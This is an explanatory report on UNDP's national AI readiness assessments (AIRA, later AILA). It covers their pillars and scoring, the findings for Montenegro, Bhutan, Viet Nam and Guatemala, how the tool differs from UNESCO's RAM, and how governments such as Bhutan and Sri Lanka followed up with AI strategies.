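# UNDP's national AI readiness assessments: what they found and what governments did next

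## What is a UNDP AI readiness assessment, and where has it been used?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's development agency, has offered governments an assessment of their AI readiness since 2023. AI readiness means how prepared a country is to benefit from artificial intelligence and limit its harms, as a user of AI, a supporter of its development and a regulator. UNDP works through country offices, in more than 170 countries and territories according to its *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026). For each assessment, UNDP staff and the host government gather evidence over several months from officials, companies, universities and civil society, and the work ends in a report with recommendations. UNDP first called the tool the AI Readiness Assessment (AIRA) and has called it the Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA) since 2024.

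Several governments that took an assessment had no national AI strategy, a document that sets a country's goals, responsibilities and planned actions for AI, and wanted a baseline before writing one. Sri Lanka had already appointed a committee to draft its strategy when a UNDP team arrived in October 2023. Guatemala's Presidential Commission for Open and Electronic Government began its assessment in 2025 to prepare for a future strategy, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Fund, a UN financing body, paid for the programme behind the assessment. UNDP also argues that a country with good data infrastructure can still fail to use it because the officials with the power to decide lack the vocabulary and practical experience to commission or govern AI.

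### From AIRA to AILA

In a two-page note of January 2023, UNDP (2023) defined AI readiness as how far a government could benefit from AI and contain the risks, both through its policies for the AI economy and through its own use of AI in public services. This definition covered only governments and was narrower than UNDP's current one. Officials filled in a questionnaire about their own government at a workshop, and UNDP let them decide which sectors mattered. UNDP told governments without a strategy that work on digital infrastructure, start-ups or science education already counted towards readiness, and it offered help with the next steps.

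UNDP developed the theory with Oxford Insights, the British consultancy that produces the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking of the world's governments. *Are countries ready for AI?* (2023), UNDP's public announcement that April, again named Oxford Insights as co-designer. By then the method had expanded to include interviews as well as surveys and workshops with civil servants, and UNDP called it qualitative. In a later, undated description, UNDP says the tool was developed within the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI and that the ethics part follows the framework of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

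UNDP renamed the existing tool in 2024. When UNDP launched Sri Lanka's assessment, the State Minister of Technology, Kanaka Herath, said that AIRA would help the country see where it stood. UNDP's *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the original remark, and UNDP's web page for the renamed tool, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment*, repeats it with the new name inserted in brackets. Bhutan's assessment, which UNDP carried out in 2024, still used the old name when it was published in January 2025.

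### The pillars, old and new

An assessment examines a country in three broad areas, called pillars. UNDP replaced the original pillars some time after it renamed the assessment. Mongolia's assessment, which began in January 2025 as an AILA, still used the original pillars, as did the Viet Nam and Montenegro reports of that spring. Guatemala's was using the current pillars by the time its first results came out in February 2026, but UNDP's general web page on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the original ones in August 2026.

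| Original pillar | What it examines | Current pillar | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government as enabler | Vision, policy and regulation for AI; infrastructure, skills and innovation funding | AI ecosystem | Data, talent, infrastructure and sustainability |
| Government as user | Capacity to adopt AI in public services, planning and data management | AI for government | Use of AI in services and policymaking; leadership, capacity and digital systems |
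| Ethical AI | Transparency, safety, inclusion and accountability | AI regulation and ethics | Legal frameworks, ethical standards and mechanisms of public trust |

The middle row hardly changed. The top row used to cover what the state does for AI and now covers what the country has, which fits the "whole-of-society approach" UNDP says it now takes. Sustainability was also added, so the assessors in Guatemala looked at energy efficiency and clean power for computing. The third pillar gained regulation, which UNDP had previously placed under the government's role as enabler. A country with no AI law may therefore lose points under a different pillar depending on when UNDP assessed it, so pillar scores from before and after the change are a poor basis for comparison.

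Some reports give scores of up to 5, which correspond to five maturity phases. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024*, the Bhutan report, names these phases basic, opportunistic, systematic, differentiating and transformational. Guatemala was rated basic on regulation and ethics because it had no clear framework, and opportunistic overall because its AI efforts were isolated and lacked national coordination. Montenegro's preparations for AI in public services were rated systematic because they were coordinated, though early, according to the summary of UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024). In its role as an enabler, the country was rated differentiating for building up infrastructure, skills and innovation funding.

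Montenegro scored 1.4 for ethical AI (opportunistic), 2.4 as a user (systematic) and 3.2 as an enabler (differentiating), while Guatemala scored 2.0 overall (opportunistic). These scores are consistent with bands one point wide, starting with basic at 0 to 1. If so, a score of 2.4 out of 5 belongs to phase three, and rounding it down to phase two would place the country one phase too low.

### How an assessment runs

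UNDP offers a methodology note for AILA on the tool's web page, and accounts from individual countries show how the work goes in practice.

An assessment begins with a request, often made through UNDP's own programmes. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), a synthesis of the completed assessments, lists both government demand and UNDP's country-level priorities as reasons for undertaking them. Since 2025, many have been part of the AI Sprint, UNDP's wider programme of AI support, which also includes strategy drafting and training. For its Europe and Central Asia region, UNDP invited its country offices to express interest in particular kinds of help and then selected countries, according to the slides in UNDP's *Making AI work for human development*.

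Desk research comes next. At a kick-off workshop in Ulaanbaatar on 15 January 2025, UNDP (2025) announced that Mongolia's assessment would combine public data with surveys, workshops and UNDP's in-house analysis. Ministries and other public bodies learned about the method at the workshop, where data collection also began.

UNDP commonly launches the survey at such a workshop. More than 80 officials attended the one in Sri Lanka. In Bhutan, over 30 civil servants attended and UNDP had collected more than 30 responses by the end of the event, so the respondents seem to have been roughly the people who attended. The interviews included a wider range of groups. UNDP's *Advancing AI and Data for Sustainable Development in Bhutan* (2024), a first-hand account by one of its policy analysts, describes interviews and focus groups with over 20 stakeholder groups in the capital, including seven ministries,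 three academic institutions, five private-sector partners and the Bhutan AI Society, a grassroots group concerned with ethical AI.

Guatemala's consultation had a different shape. Ten specialists in digital transformation and AI met on 9 September 2025 to discuss government use, skills and infrastructure, and safeguards. A national workshop the next day drew 56 people from 35 institutions, including technology and finance companies. (The Joint SDG Fund dates the formal launch to October, after both meetings.)

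Participants can then check the findings at validation workshops before the report becomes final. Mongolia's report came out seven months after the kick-off workshop, and Bhutan's came out nearly eight months after UNDP's account of the workshop there. In Viet Nam, UNDP shared the work with a local research body, the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development.

The recommendations are meant to inform strategies, policies, specific uses of AI and investments. In its regional slides, UNDP describes an assessment as a "phase one entry point" to deeper UNDP support the following year, so the organisation that identifies a country's gaps also offers to help fill them.

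### UNESCO's separate tool

Many reports with "AI readiness assessment" in the title come from UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), not from AIRA or AILA. RAM measures a country against the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states approved in November 2021. The UNESCO secretariat and outside experts built the method by turning the Recommendation's themes into indicators, according to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*. UNESCO hires national experts to carry out the assessment, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. They assess five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technological and infrastructural.

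The two tools overlap a good deal, since both cover law, skills and infrastructure. RAM measures a country against an ethical standard that governments have already endorsed and identifies the institutional and regulatory changes needed to meet it. AILA is based on UNDP's own framework for digital transformation and covers how a government could use AI as fully as how it should restrain it. UNDP describes the two as complementary.

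RAM has also spread to many more countries. In early 2026, TTT's *UNESCO Helps Assess T&T's AI Readiness* reported that UNESCO's regional director put the number at over 70. This wide use and the similar names explain much of the confusion. The readiness reports for Namibia and the Maldives are both RAMs, and Plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* described the Maldives' report as the first published by any South Asian country. Bangladesh is the hardest case because UNDP hosts the report on its website. Yet the description of UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) opens with UNESCO's Recommendation and mentions neither AIRA nor AILA, so the web address alone is not enough reason to count it as one of UNDP's national assessments.

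On 26 November 2025, Trinidad and Tobago's Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence launched a National AI Assessment that would combine AILA and RAM, with public findings due in March or April 2026, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Could AI be Trinidad and Tobago's new 'oil and gas' frontier?* (2025). UNDP's representative, Ugo Blanco, said at the launch that the UN had not combined the two agencies' strengths in this way in any other country, according to TTT's *T&T Launches Landmark National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Readiness Assessment*.

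The two exercises ran on separate timetables. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported that the AILA launch was followed by a RAM survey, open to companies, universities, civil society and youth groups as well as public bodies, and then by a week of sector consultations in January 2026. On 27 February, over 50 people met at the University of the West Indies to validate the RAM findings. TTT's *Ministry Advances National AI Readiness Through UNESCO Validation Workshop* reported that the ministry listed the AILA as a separate initiative in the same programme. UWI St. Augustine's *UWI Hosts UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology Validation Workshop* (2026) said that UNESCO's country report was expected in April. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a September review of its work in the country, described a National AI Framework in development but did not mention an AILA report.

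Malawi has also had both assessments. UNDP counts it among the countries that have had an AILA. NCST, Malawi's science and technology commission, reported that officials and experts met there in July 2026 to validate a RAM report that the education ministry and the National Commission for UNESCO were preparing.

### Which countries have had one

UNDP cites "more than 15 countries" on its AILA page and 21 national assessments on its AI Sprint page. Neither page is dated, and the totals probably differ because UNDP wrote the pages at different times. The most reliable total, from the synthesis report of 6 July 2026, is 26 AILAs completed between 2024 and 2026, with 10 more underway. UNDP does not name the countries in its summary of that report, and it warns there that they are not a statistically representative sample.

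At least eight countries have left a public trace that ties them to AIRA or AILA by name.

| Region | Report published | Assessment made, publication unconfirmed | Underway when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | | Malawi | |
| Asia and the Pacific | Bhutan (January 2025, as AIRA); Viet Nam (April 2025); Mongolia (August 2025) | Sri Lanka (begun October 2023, as AIRA) | |
| Europe and Central Asia | Montenegro (May 2025) | | |
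| Latin America and the Caribbean | | | Guatemala (first scores February 2026); Trinidad and Tobago (launched November 2025) |

The table leaves out countries that appear in UNDP's accounts of its AI work but whose support UNDP does not describe as an AILA. Ghana and Zimbabwe, for instance, received help with their strategies and training for officials, and Mauritius received a national consultation. The AI Sprint covers more than 60 projects in over 40 countries, and landscape assessments are only one kind of project.

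Bhutan is probably one of the 26, though this is uncertain. Its report uses the old name, and the synthesis counts only AILAs. But the dates fit, and UNDP has relabelled Sri Lanka's older assessment as an AILA on its website, even in the minister's quotation.

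## What did the country reports find?

In Montenegro, Bhutan and Viet Nam, UNDP's assessors found good internet coverage but little computing power for AI. Public bodies did not share their data well, the state employed few AI specialists, and rules and oversight were weak or missing. Early results from Guatemala are similar, except that infrastructure there was generally weak. UNDP has also published full reports in Spanish on Colombia (UNDP, 2024) and Ecuador (UNDP, *AILA*, 2025).

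### Montenegro: what lies behind a score

Montenegro's assessment focused on state institutions. It covered public policies, institutional capacity, IT infrastructure, the quality and availability of data, and public employees' skills, according to UNDP's *Montenegro presents its first AI Readiness Assessment Report for the Public Administration* (2025). The European Union paid for the work through an electronic services project set up in response to COVID-19, according to UNDP's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient and transparent public administration*.

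Montenegro scored 2.4 out of 5 as a user of AI, which put it in the "systematic" phase. But officials had adopted few AI tools, and most of the use was by individuals trying products such as ChatGPT, according to the summary of UNDP's report. The government had no national AI strategy, no dedicated system for buying AI, and limited capacity to develop AI in-house.

The country scored highest as an enabler of AI, at 3.2 (differentiating). 4G networks reached 98% of the population and 5G networks 75%. But digital infrastructure lagged in rural areas, technical skills were insufficient, and the rules governing innovation needed modernising. The assessors considered the country's written data policies robust but wanted better implementation, particularly for open data. The coverage figures measure how many people can get online, but not whether two ministries can exchange records or whether either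 has the computing power to run an AI system.

Ethical AI was the weakest pillar, at 1.4 (opportunistic). Institutions gave little support to transparency, safety, inclusion or public accountability. Ethics audits and ways for people to challenge algorithmic decisions were underdeveloped.

Montenegro's data protection law dated from 2008, eight years before the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. The assessors expected a replacement in line with EU rules in 2025, but the European Commission's report on the country that year found that the law was still not aligned, according to Digital Watch. The assessment's summary does not link the law to a particular score, so its effect on the score of 1.4 is unclear. Montenegro had also signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in November 2024, but signing it does not by itself create an office where people can appeal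 against automated decisions.

The summary contains no rule for turning a score into a phase, but the scores themselves exclude two obvious candidates:

- **Rounding to the nearest whole number.** This would turn 1.4 into 1, the basic phase, but UNDP rated it opportunistic, the second phase.
- **Five equal bands on a scale from 1 to 5.** Each band would be 0.8 points wide, so basic would run from 1 to 1.8 and would again include 1.4.

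One-point bands starting at 0 still fit best, but their exact boundaries are inferred from Montenegro's three scores and Guatemala's 2.0, which UNDP produced with the newer pillars. The line between opportunistic and systematic could fall anywhere between 2.0 and 2.4, and the line between systematic and differentiating anywhere between 2.4 and 3.2. Two countries with almost the same score could be in different phases.

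A single national figure would also hide large differences between the scores. Montenegro's three scores average 2.3, which would probably count as systematic, but the country was two phases further ahead as an enabler than on ethics.

The recommendations match the gaps fairly closely. UNDP proposed a national strategy, a body for AI governance and ethics, a national open data portal, better cloud infrastructure, and training for technical and non-technical staff. It advised Montenegro to begin in sectors where the country already has an advantage, such as tourism, energy and environmental protection. The report's official page, UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025), lists public administration instead of energy among its examples.

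### Bhutan: good foundations, few specialists

Bhutan's assessors combined the workshop survey, which drew just over 30 responses on the day, with interviews and focus groups. UNDP's summary of the report doesn't include the final number of respondents or any scores. According to the summary, Bhutan has strong digital infrastructure and a sound policy base, and its main problems are skills, funding and the lack of a comprehensive ethical framework.

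The skills shortage began in the universities. According to BBS's *UNDP highlights Bhutan’s AI challenges in new report* (2025), the assessment found that Bhutan had no undergraduate programmes in AI, machine learning, software development or data science. Universities had only begun to introduce AI-related courses. Limited research funding also made it hard for public agencies and private companies to test AI systems before committing to them. A country in this position will have few people who can judge whether the AI products it buys work.

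In the local press article *Bhutan Paves the Way for AI Growth*, Gurung reports that Bhutan has a fibre-optic backbone and widespread 4G, and that it was planning a third internet gateway and improvements to the government data centre. But the country depends on its neighbours for international bandwidth, which keeps internet costs high, and it has little access to advanced AI hardware. Gurung explicitly credits only the recommendations to the assessment, so some of this detail may come from elsewhere.

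The assessors recommended a central government data portal to bring together data held in separate stores, AI training for civil servants, stronger cybersecurity, and incentives to attract AI talent and businesses. They also recommended training officials in AI procurement so that AI projects would include ethical requirements from the start. Procurement matters in a country with few developers of its own because a contract may be the government's best chance to set conditions on how a system works.

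Later government documents support parts of this diagnosis. GovTech Agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) reported that 80% of public service systems were digital, but that people still had to visit several offices because the systems were not integrated. Poor information sharing caused delays and inconsistent data. The strategy also places Bhutan at the "active" stage of AI maturity and aims for "systemic". Both terms come from a model by the consultancy Gartner, not from UNDP's assessment. Gartner's "systemic" (its fourth level) is easily confused with UNDP's "systematic" (its third).

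The government has also collected its own evidence on AI skills. The Royal Civil Service Commission and GovTech Agency's *AI Skills Assessment Report* (2025) describes a survey that drew 2,757 responses from professional and management staff in 54 agencies, roughly 90 times as many as UNDP's workshop survey. It covered civil servants' awareness of AI, their use of it and their training needs, so it is a better guide to skills inside government than the workshop survey. It cannot replace the assessment's findings on universities, research funding or law.

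### Viet Nam: two studies and two doubtful figures

Two related studies of Viet Nam are easy to confuse. UNDP published the AILA in April 2025 with the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development (IPS), the local research body. *A Quick Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Government Agencies in Vietnam* (2025) reports a separate study that IPS carried out with UNDP in 2024, based mainly on more than 30 interviews. The two organisations held a seminar under the AILA name on 18 March 2025, but press coverage described a report based on more than 30 interviews, which matches the Quick Review.

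The Vietnamese-language document that UNDP (2025) posted on its website in April is probably the Quick Review, not a translation of the AILA, because its file name translates roughly as "rapid assessment of AI use in Vietnamese state agencies".

Speakers at the seminar described a government that already used AI but struggled to expand its use. Agencies had virtual assistants for administrative work, facial recognition for public security and intelligent traffic monitoring, according to UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025). The state held very large datasets, but these were fragmented and agencies shared little data, which held back larger systems. Public bodies employed few AI experts and relied heavily on private companies. The state budget was limited, and financial mechanisms made it hard to invest in AI.

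Viet Nam also differed from Montenegro and Bhutan in already having a national AI strategy. The strategy aims to make the country one of the top three in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030, according to UNDP's *AI could widen global inequalities*, which also describes strong political will and nearly universal 4G coverage. Yet the legal framework and technical standards were incomplete, especially on data management and ethics. UNDP's official summary of the assessment, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025), points to limited data access and weak safeguards. Its recommended actions include a national AI strategy even though Viet Nam already had one, so UNDP may have meant a revision.

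VietnamPlus' *Report flags gaps in Vietnam’s AI push in public sector* reports that about 87% of public sector projects involving AI were dormant, and that 70% of the businesses and organisations surveyed rated their AI efforts as minimally effective. Neither figure appears in UNDP's account of the seminar or in its summary of the AILA. The article does not explain what counted as dormant, how many projects the researchers examined or who answered the survey. About 30 interviews could reveal why projects stall, but they would be a weak basis for estimating how many projects across a whole government have stalled.

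Both numbers also match familiar statistics about companies in general. In 2019 the technology website VentureBeat popularised the claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production. That year, a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group found that seven in ten companies had seen little or no impact from AI. The Vietnamese researchers may have cited these figures as background, and a reporter may then have mistaken them for findings about Viet Nam. Without confirmation from the original passage, neither figure is a reliable measure of AI in Viet Nam's public sector.

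The advice to the government was cautious. The seminar compared narrow AI systems for particular sectors with basic research and the development of large models. Narrow systems cost less, are easier to control and use data that agencies already have, while large models need heavy spending and advanced computing infrastructure. Under UNDP's roadmap, the government starts with a specific problem at a particular agency, runs a controlled trial, and expands the system only after it has proved effective.

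### Guatemala, Malawi and Mongolia

Guatemala's early results, from February 2026, include reasons for its rating on each current pillar. The wider AI ecosystem was rated opportunistic because talent, investment and infrastructure were all weak, according to the Joint SDG Fund. Government use of AI was also rated opportunistic. Agencies had trouble expanding projects because responsibility was dispersed, institutional capacity was limited and data management systems were fragmented. Regulation and ethics were rated lowest, at basic.

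For Malawi, UNDP has given only the main themes: responsible data management, skills, computing power and safe ways to test AI systems. These resemble the concerns in the other countries, but without scores or supporting detail it is hard to tell how serious each problem is.

The official description of UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025) calls it a baseline of the country's readiness to adopt, use and govern AI, but gives no scores or specific findings. An official from Mongolia's digital ministry presented the main results at an event, along with those of a separate exercise on the country's possible AI futures in 2050. The four scenarios in UNDP's *AI and Mongolia*, including a cultural renaissance called "Digital Airag", belong to the futures exercise and are not findings about Mongolia's readiness.

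### How the countries compare

The table lists the main findings for the four countries for which there is enough detail to compare. The findings describe each country at the time of its assessment, and Guatemala's are preliminary.

| | Montenegro | Bhutan | Viet Nam | Guatemala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | No AI strategy; old data protection law; weak means to contest algorithmic decisions | No AI strategy; no comprehensive ethical framework | AI strategy in place; incomplete law and standards; weak safeguards | No clear regulatory framework; dispersed responsibility |
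| **Data** | Good policies on paper; poor exchange between institutions | Separate stores of data; central portal recommended | Very large datasets, fragmented between agencies | Fragmented data management |
| **Infrastructure** | 98% 4G coverage; rural gaps; little designed for AI | Fibre and widespread 4G; costly bandwidth; little AI hardware | Nearly universal 4G; more computing power and data centres needed | A general weakness |
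| **Skills** | Limited capacity to develop AI in government | No undergraduate degrees in AI or data science | Few experts in government; reliance on companies | Shortage of talent |

Ethics and oversight are a problem in all four countries. They received the lowest rating in Montenegro and Guatemala, the only two countries in the table with published ratings. Viet Nam had this problem despite having a strategy, as its government had set ambitious goals for AI before completing the rules for using it.

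The data problem is mostly about access. All four governments had records, but their systems did not connect well or agencies did not share what they held. New hardware alone would not fix this, because ministries also need common technical standards, the authority to exchange records, and data protection rules that people can trust. In Montenegro, the assessors approved of the data policies but still found that institutions needed to exchange data more effectively.

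In these findings, "infrastructure" covers both internet access and the computing capacity that AI systems need. Montenegro, Bhutan and Viet Nam had done well at connecting people to the internet, as measured by mobile coverage, but had much less computing capacity. A high infrastructure rating can therefore be accurate for online public services but misleading about a government's ability to run AI.

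The shortage of specialists differed by country. Bhutan was not yet producing graduates in the relevant fields, so building a workforce will take years. In Viet Nam, the private sector had expertise that the government lacked, and the immediate risk was that the government would depend on suppliers. Montenegro's government also had little capacity to develop AI, and it had no dedicated procurement system, which left it less prepared to manage suppliers.

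Some of the similarity may arise because assessors use a common framework to ask every government about the same subjects. UNDP's Colombian report and its analyst's account of the Bhutan workshop also use nearly the same words to argue that governments ready for AI will gain an advantage in trade, production and security. Broad recommendations on skills, data and ethics are likely to recur under a common framework, but the framework cannot explain specific facts such as Bhutan's missing degrees.

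These results do not support ranking the countries. UNDP said at the Montenegro launch that its method allows benchmarking, but its 2026 synthesis neither ranks countries nor combines their scores. Montenegro's score of 3.2 as an enabler and Guatemala's rating of "opportunistic" for its AI ecosystem also come from different sets of pillars.

The countries differed most clearly in how much their governments already used AI. Officials in Montenegro were mostly trying out chatbots on their own, and Bhutan was still building the conditions for wider use. Viet Nam already used facial recognition in public security, which VietnamPlus listed among the successes. Weak safeguards are a more urgent problem there because a wrong match could already affect someone who has no clear way to challenge it.

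## What did governments do after their assessments?

The clearest follow-up was in Bhutan, where the government issued a national AI strategy in 2025 that names UNDP's assessment and aims to close the gaps it identified. Sri Lanka's draft strategy of July 2024 also cites an assessment, and Guatemala planned to use the results of its own assessment to write a strategy in 2026. In Viet Nam, Montenegro and Mongolia, the link between the assessment and later policy is weak or undocumented.

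A policy that follows an assessment may have other causes. Some governments had decided to write a strategy before UNDP arrived, and other organisations were advising them at the same time. The best evidence of influence is a government document that cites the assessment and adopts advice so specific that it is unlikely to have come from another source. Adopting general advice, such as training officials or writing ethical guidelines, is weak evidence because most AI strategies contain it.

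### Bhutan: a strategy that cites the assessment

UNDP published Bhutan's assessment on 27 January 2025. By 13 February GovTech, the government's technology agency, was drafting a national AI strategy and setting up a central data-sharing platform, BBS reported. Work on both projects had probably begun before the assessment was published, since only 17 days had passed. But GovTech had helped run the assessment's workshops in 2024, so its officials may have known the findings well before publication.

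Bhutan had other outside advisers besides UNDP. On 15 and 16 July, GovTech hosted a workshop on AI for development with the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, the consultancy Eurasia Group and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, according to Bhutan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and External Trade (2025). GovTech was still drafting the strategy then, according to BBS's *Bhutan launches AI for Development Workshop to boost economic growth*.

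GovTech Agency wrote that the finished strategy "directly addresses the critical gaps" from the AIRA. The executive summary also uses UNDP's original pillars, describing the government as an enabler and a user of AI and referring to gaps in "Ethical AI". This shared vocabulary suggests that the drafters used the assessment while writing the strategy, rather than just adding a reference to it at the end.

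GovTech chose eight areas in which to use AI, from agriculture to culture and language. It also chose seven "enablers", the conditions that projects in any of those areas would need. Most of the recommendations from BBS, Gurung and UNDP correspond to one of these enablers.

| UNDP's recommendation | Matching action in the strategy | Enabler |
|---|---|---|
| Central data portal and common rules for sharing data | Platforms for storing and sharing data; a national data governance framework | Infrastructure; governance and regulations |
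| Ethical framework | National guidelines on ethical AI; a review of existing laws; a national AI governing body | Governance and regulations |
| Stronger cybersecurity | AI risk assessment within the national cybersecurity strategy | Cybersecurity |
| AI education, training and public awareness | AI in school and university curricula; literacy programmes for everyone | Skills and talent development |
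| Incentives and partnerships to attract talent and businesses | Measures to keep and attract experts; public-private partnerships; financial rewards for investment | Skills and talent development; collaboration; funding support |
| Training officials in AI procurement | None listed | None |

The remaining enabler, research and development, covers better research facilities and support for publishing papers. It addresses the assessors' finding that research money was scarce.

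Procurement training is the clearest omission. It was one of UNDP's most specific recommendations, so including it would have been good evidence of UNDP's influence.

Bhutan's data governance framework matches UNDP's recommendation to strengthen data governance, but may not be a direct result of it. The National Statistics Bureau's *National Data Governance Framework* (2025) traces the framework to a separate baseline report from 2024, which had identified fragmented data management, unclear institutional roles and weak privacy protection. The Cabinet Secretary's *Approval of the National Data Governance Framework (NDGF)* (2025) is dated 10 July, when GovTech was still drafting the strategy that lists the framework as something to develop.

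GovTech gave rough time frames for its planned uses of AI but set no deadlines for the ethical guidelines, the legal review or the governing body. Funding is also uncertain. Bhutan had no dedicated AI budget when GovTech wrote the strategy, and relied on general spending on digital transformation and a five-year AI lab programme. GovTech proposed to set money aside for AI and start pilot projects, but did not give an amount.

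The AI lab opened in 2024, so it cannot be a result of the published assessment either. After a year, it was developing two tools, one for mental health and one for climate alerts, according to BBS's *AI lab program marks first year* (2025).

In late 2026 the strategy is still in its short-term phase, which covers the first two years. GovTech plans to review the actions annually, when agencies prepare their work plans, and the whole strategy after five years, around 2030. The strategy's main target is level 4 on Gartner's maturity scale. GovTech set the same target in its own five-year plan, with a deadline of 2029, and will measure progress through a capability assessment report (GovTech Agency, 2025). A second UNDP assessment could not show directly whether Bhutan had reached the target, because UNDP uses a different scale.

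### Training for Bhutan's civil servants

UNDP had recommended AI training for civil servants, and Bhutan's government took several steps towards it in 2025. By April, the Royal Civil Service Commission, which manages government staff, had released a guideline on generative AI with GovTech, according to Asia News Network's *New AI guidelines for Bhutan's civil servants* (2025).

The Royal Civil Service Commission and GovTech Agency then surveyed 2,757 civil servants. Of these, 67.7% used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, but 88.2% had never attended AI training. Only 736 knew about the new guideline, and about 5% of all respondents had read it in detail. Staff who were already interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so use could be lower across the whole civil service.

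The Royal Civil Service Commission responded with two training pathways, which it set out in *Calling on All Civil Servants to Embrace AI Skilling and Ethical Engagement* (2025). One starts staff without technical backgrounds on everyday use of AI tools, and the other starts future developers on programming and basic machine learning. Each has three levels, and the recommended courses are mostly free online ones from organisations such as Google, Harvard and AI Singapore. The commission also made completing foundational AI training one of civil servants' individual performance indicators.

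This was a cheap way to reach many people quickly, but about half of the staff who responded preferred training in person. The commission and GovTech promised to develop their own modules for each level, but the first courses they offered came from other organisations, and few were designed for Bhutan's government.

That August, 34 of Bhutan's nearly 30,000 civil servants attended a two-day, in-person workshop on generative AI, according to BBS's *Civil servants trained to use generative AI to enhance governance* (2025). UNESCO and the Bhutan Media Foundation ran the workshop, not UNDP.

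These measures have a much weaker link to the assessment than the strategy does. Gurung lists the commission among the bodies expected to carry out UNDP's recommendations. But the commission and GovTech presented their survey as a continuation of the generative AI guideline, and their report does not mention the AIRA.

### Sri Lanka: influence through people as well as findings

Deshani Nisansala Senanayake of UNDP's Sri Lanka country office says on UNDP's web page for the tool that the assessment "significantly contributed to the development of our AI strategy" and informed the final document. *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), the Sri Lankan government's draft for public consultation, supports part of this claim.

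The document's section on the country's readiness cites preliminary findings from the AIRA twice, once to support a positive point about new AI degrees at state and private universities, and once to support a negative one about the government cloud, where low spending on maintenance had led to outages and storage shortages. The document then calls for better cloud infrastructure.

The same section also uses several other sources, including Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, the Global Innovation Index and the Global Data Barometer. One annex contains advice for the government on how to improve its position in the Oxford Insights ranking.

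The president had already appointed a committee to write a strategy, so the AI readiness assessment (AIRA) did not prompt that decision. The first funding, 1.5 billion rupees set aside for AI in the 2024 budget, did not depend on the assessment's final results either, since the drafters still described the AIRA report as "forthcoming" that July.

UNDP's staff may have had more influence than its report. The committee's chair, Romesh Ranawana, wrote that UNDP had provided funding, organised many of the consultations and supplied people who played a key role in writing the strategy. A UNDP consultant, Sriganesh Lokanathan, was the main drafter. The committee also included Deshani Senanayake-Godigamuwe from UNDP's innovation lab in the country, who appears to be the same person as Senanayake.

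These connections make Senanayake's claim more plausible, because people who knew the findings could use them without citing the report. They also mean the claim comes from someone with a stake in both projects. UNDP might have shaped the strategy in much the same way by sending the staff without doing the assessment.

The strategy's later progress was slow. After a change of government in September 2024, the new administration held a public consultation with UNDP on 9 January 2025, which the Ministry of Digital Economy describes in *Shaping Sri Lanka's AI Future*. By June, the president's chief adviser on the digital economy, Hans Wijayasuriya, was saying that a national AI policy was still in draft and an advisory committee had been newly appointed, according to Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka emphasizes AI for digital economy growth*. UNDP was still helping with the strategy in 2025, according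 to its *Human Development progress is decelerating at an alarming rate*.

In June 2026, Sri Lanka's Cabinet approved the drafting of a digital economy bill that would cover AI and create institutions with legal powers to carry out digital policy, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026). A planned National AI Institute had still not opened in July, according to Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka’s AI future*. The institute resembles the National Centre for AI proposed in the 2024 draft strategy, but the two may be separate ideas. The strategy's formal adoption remains unconfirmed, so we cannot tell from the draft whether the assessment informed a final version.

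### Guatemala: a strategy planned from the start

Guatemala's government began its assessment in October 2025 with a future AI strategy in mind. According to the Joint SDG Fund, the assessors recommended that the strategy have clear leadership and sustainable funding. They also called for rules on ethics and security, incentives for investment, safe environments for testing AI, better data governance and more computing infrastructure. They considered the shortage of advanced skills the most critical problem and thought it was making the country more dependent on outside systems.

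The next step was to write the strategy during 2026, with a plan for carrying it out and a way to monitor progress. UNDP, UNESCO, UNICEF and Guatemala's science and technology secretariat were to contribute. If the government completes the strategy, its link to the assessment will be easy to document, though the assessment will have shaped the content and not the decision to write one. In a later overview of its work in 2026, UNDP mentioned Guatemala's assessment but did not report a finished strategy.

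### Viet Nam: new laws, but little sign of UNDP's influence

Viet Nam adopted its national AI strategy in January 2021, more than four years before UNDP published the AILA in April 2025. The assessment could have informed a revision of the strategy or later laws, and three relevant laws followed within eight months.

The National Assembly passed two of them in June 2025: a law on the digital technology industry, which has a chapter on AI, and a law on personal data protection. Drafts of both had circulated since 2024, so the assessment came late in the process. The Assembly then passed a separate AI law on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026.

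UNDP had more time to influence the AI law, and its assessors had identified weak safeguards. They could also have given lawmakers evidence of how ministries were using AI, where data sharing was failing and how much agencies relied on private suppliers. But hiring specialists, connecting databases and testing systems before expanding them depend mostly on budgets and day-to-day administration rather than on legislation.

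UNESCO also advised Viet Nam, launching its own readiness assessment (RAM) on 27 October 2025 at an event where the science and technology minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, spoke. UNESCO's assessors found that the country had no central body to coordinate AI policy and no binding way to enforce ethical principles. *Viet Nam shapes AI ethics in line with UNESCO standards* (Dang, 2025) reports that they recommended updating the national strategy and writing ethical principles into legislation.

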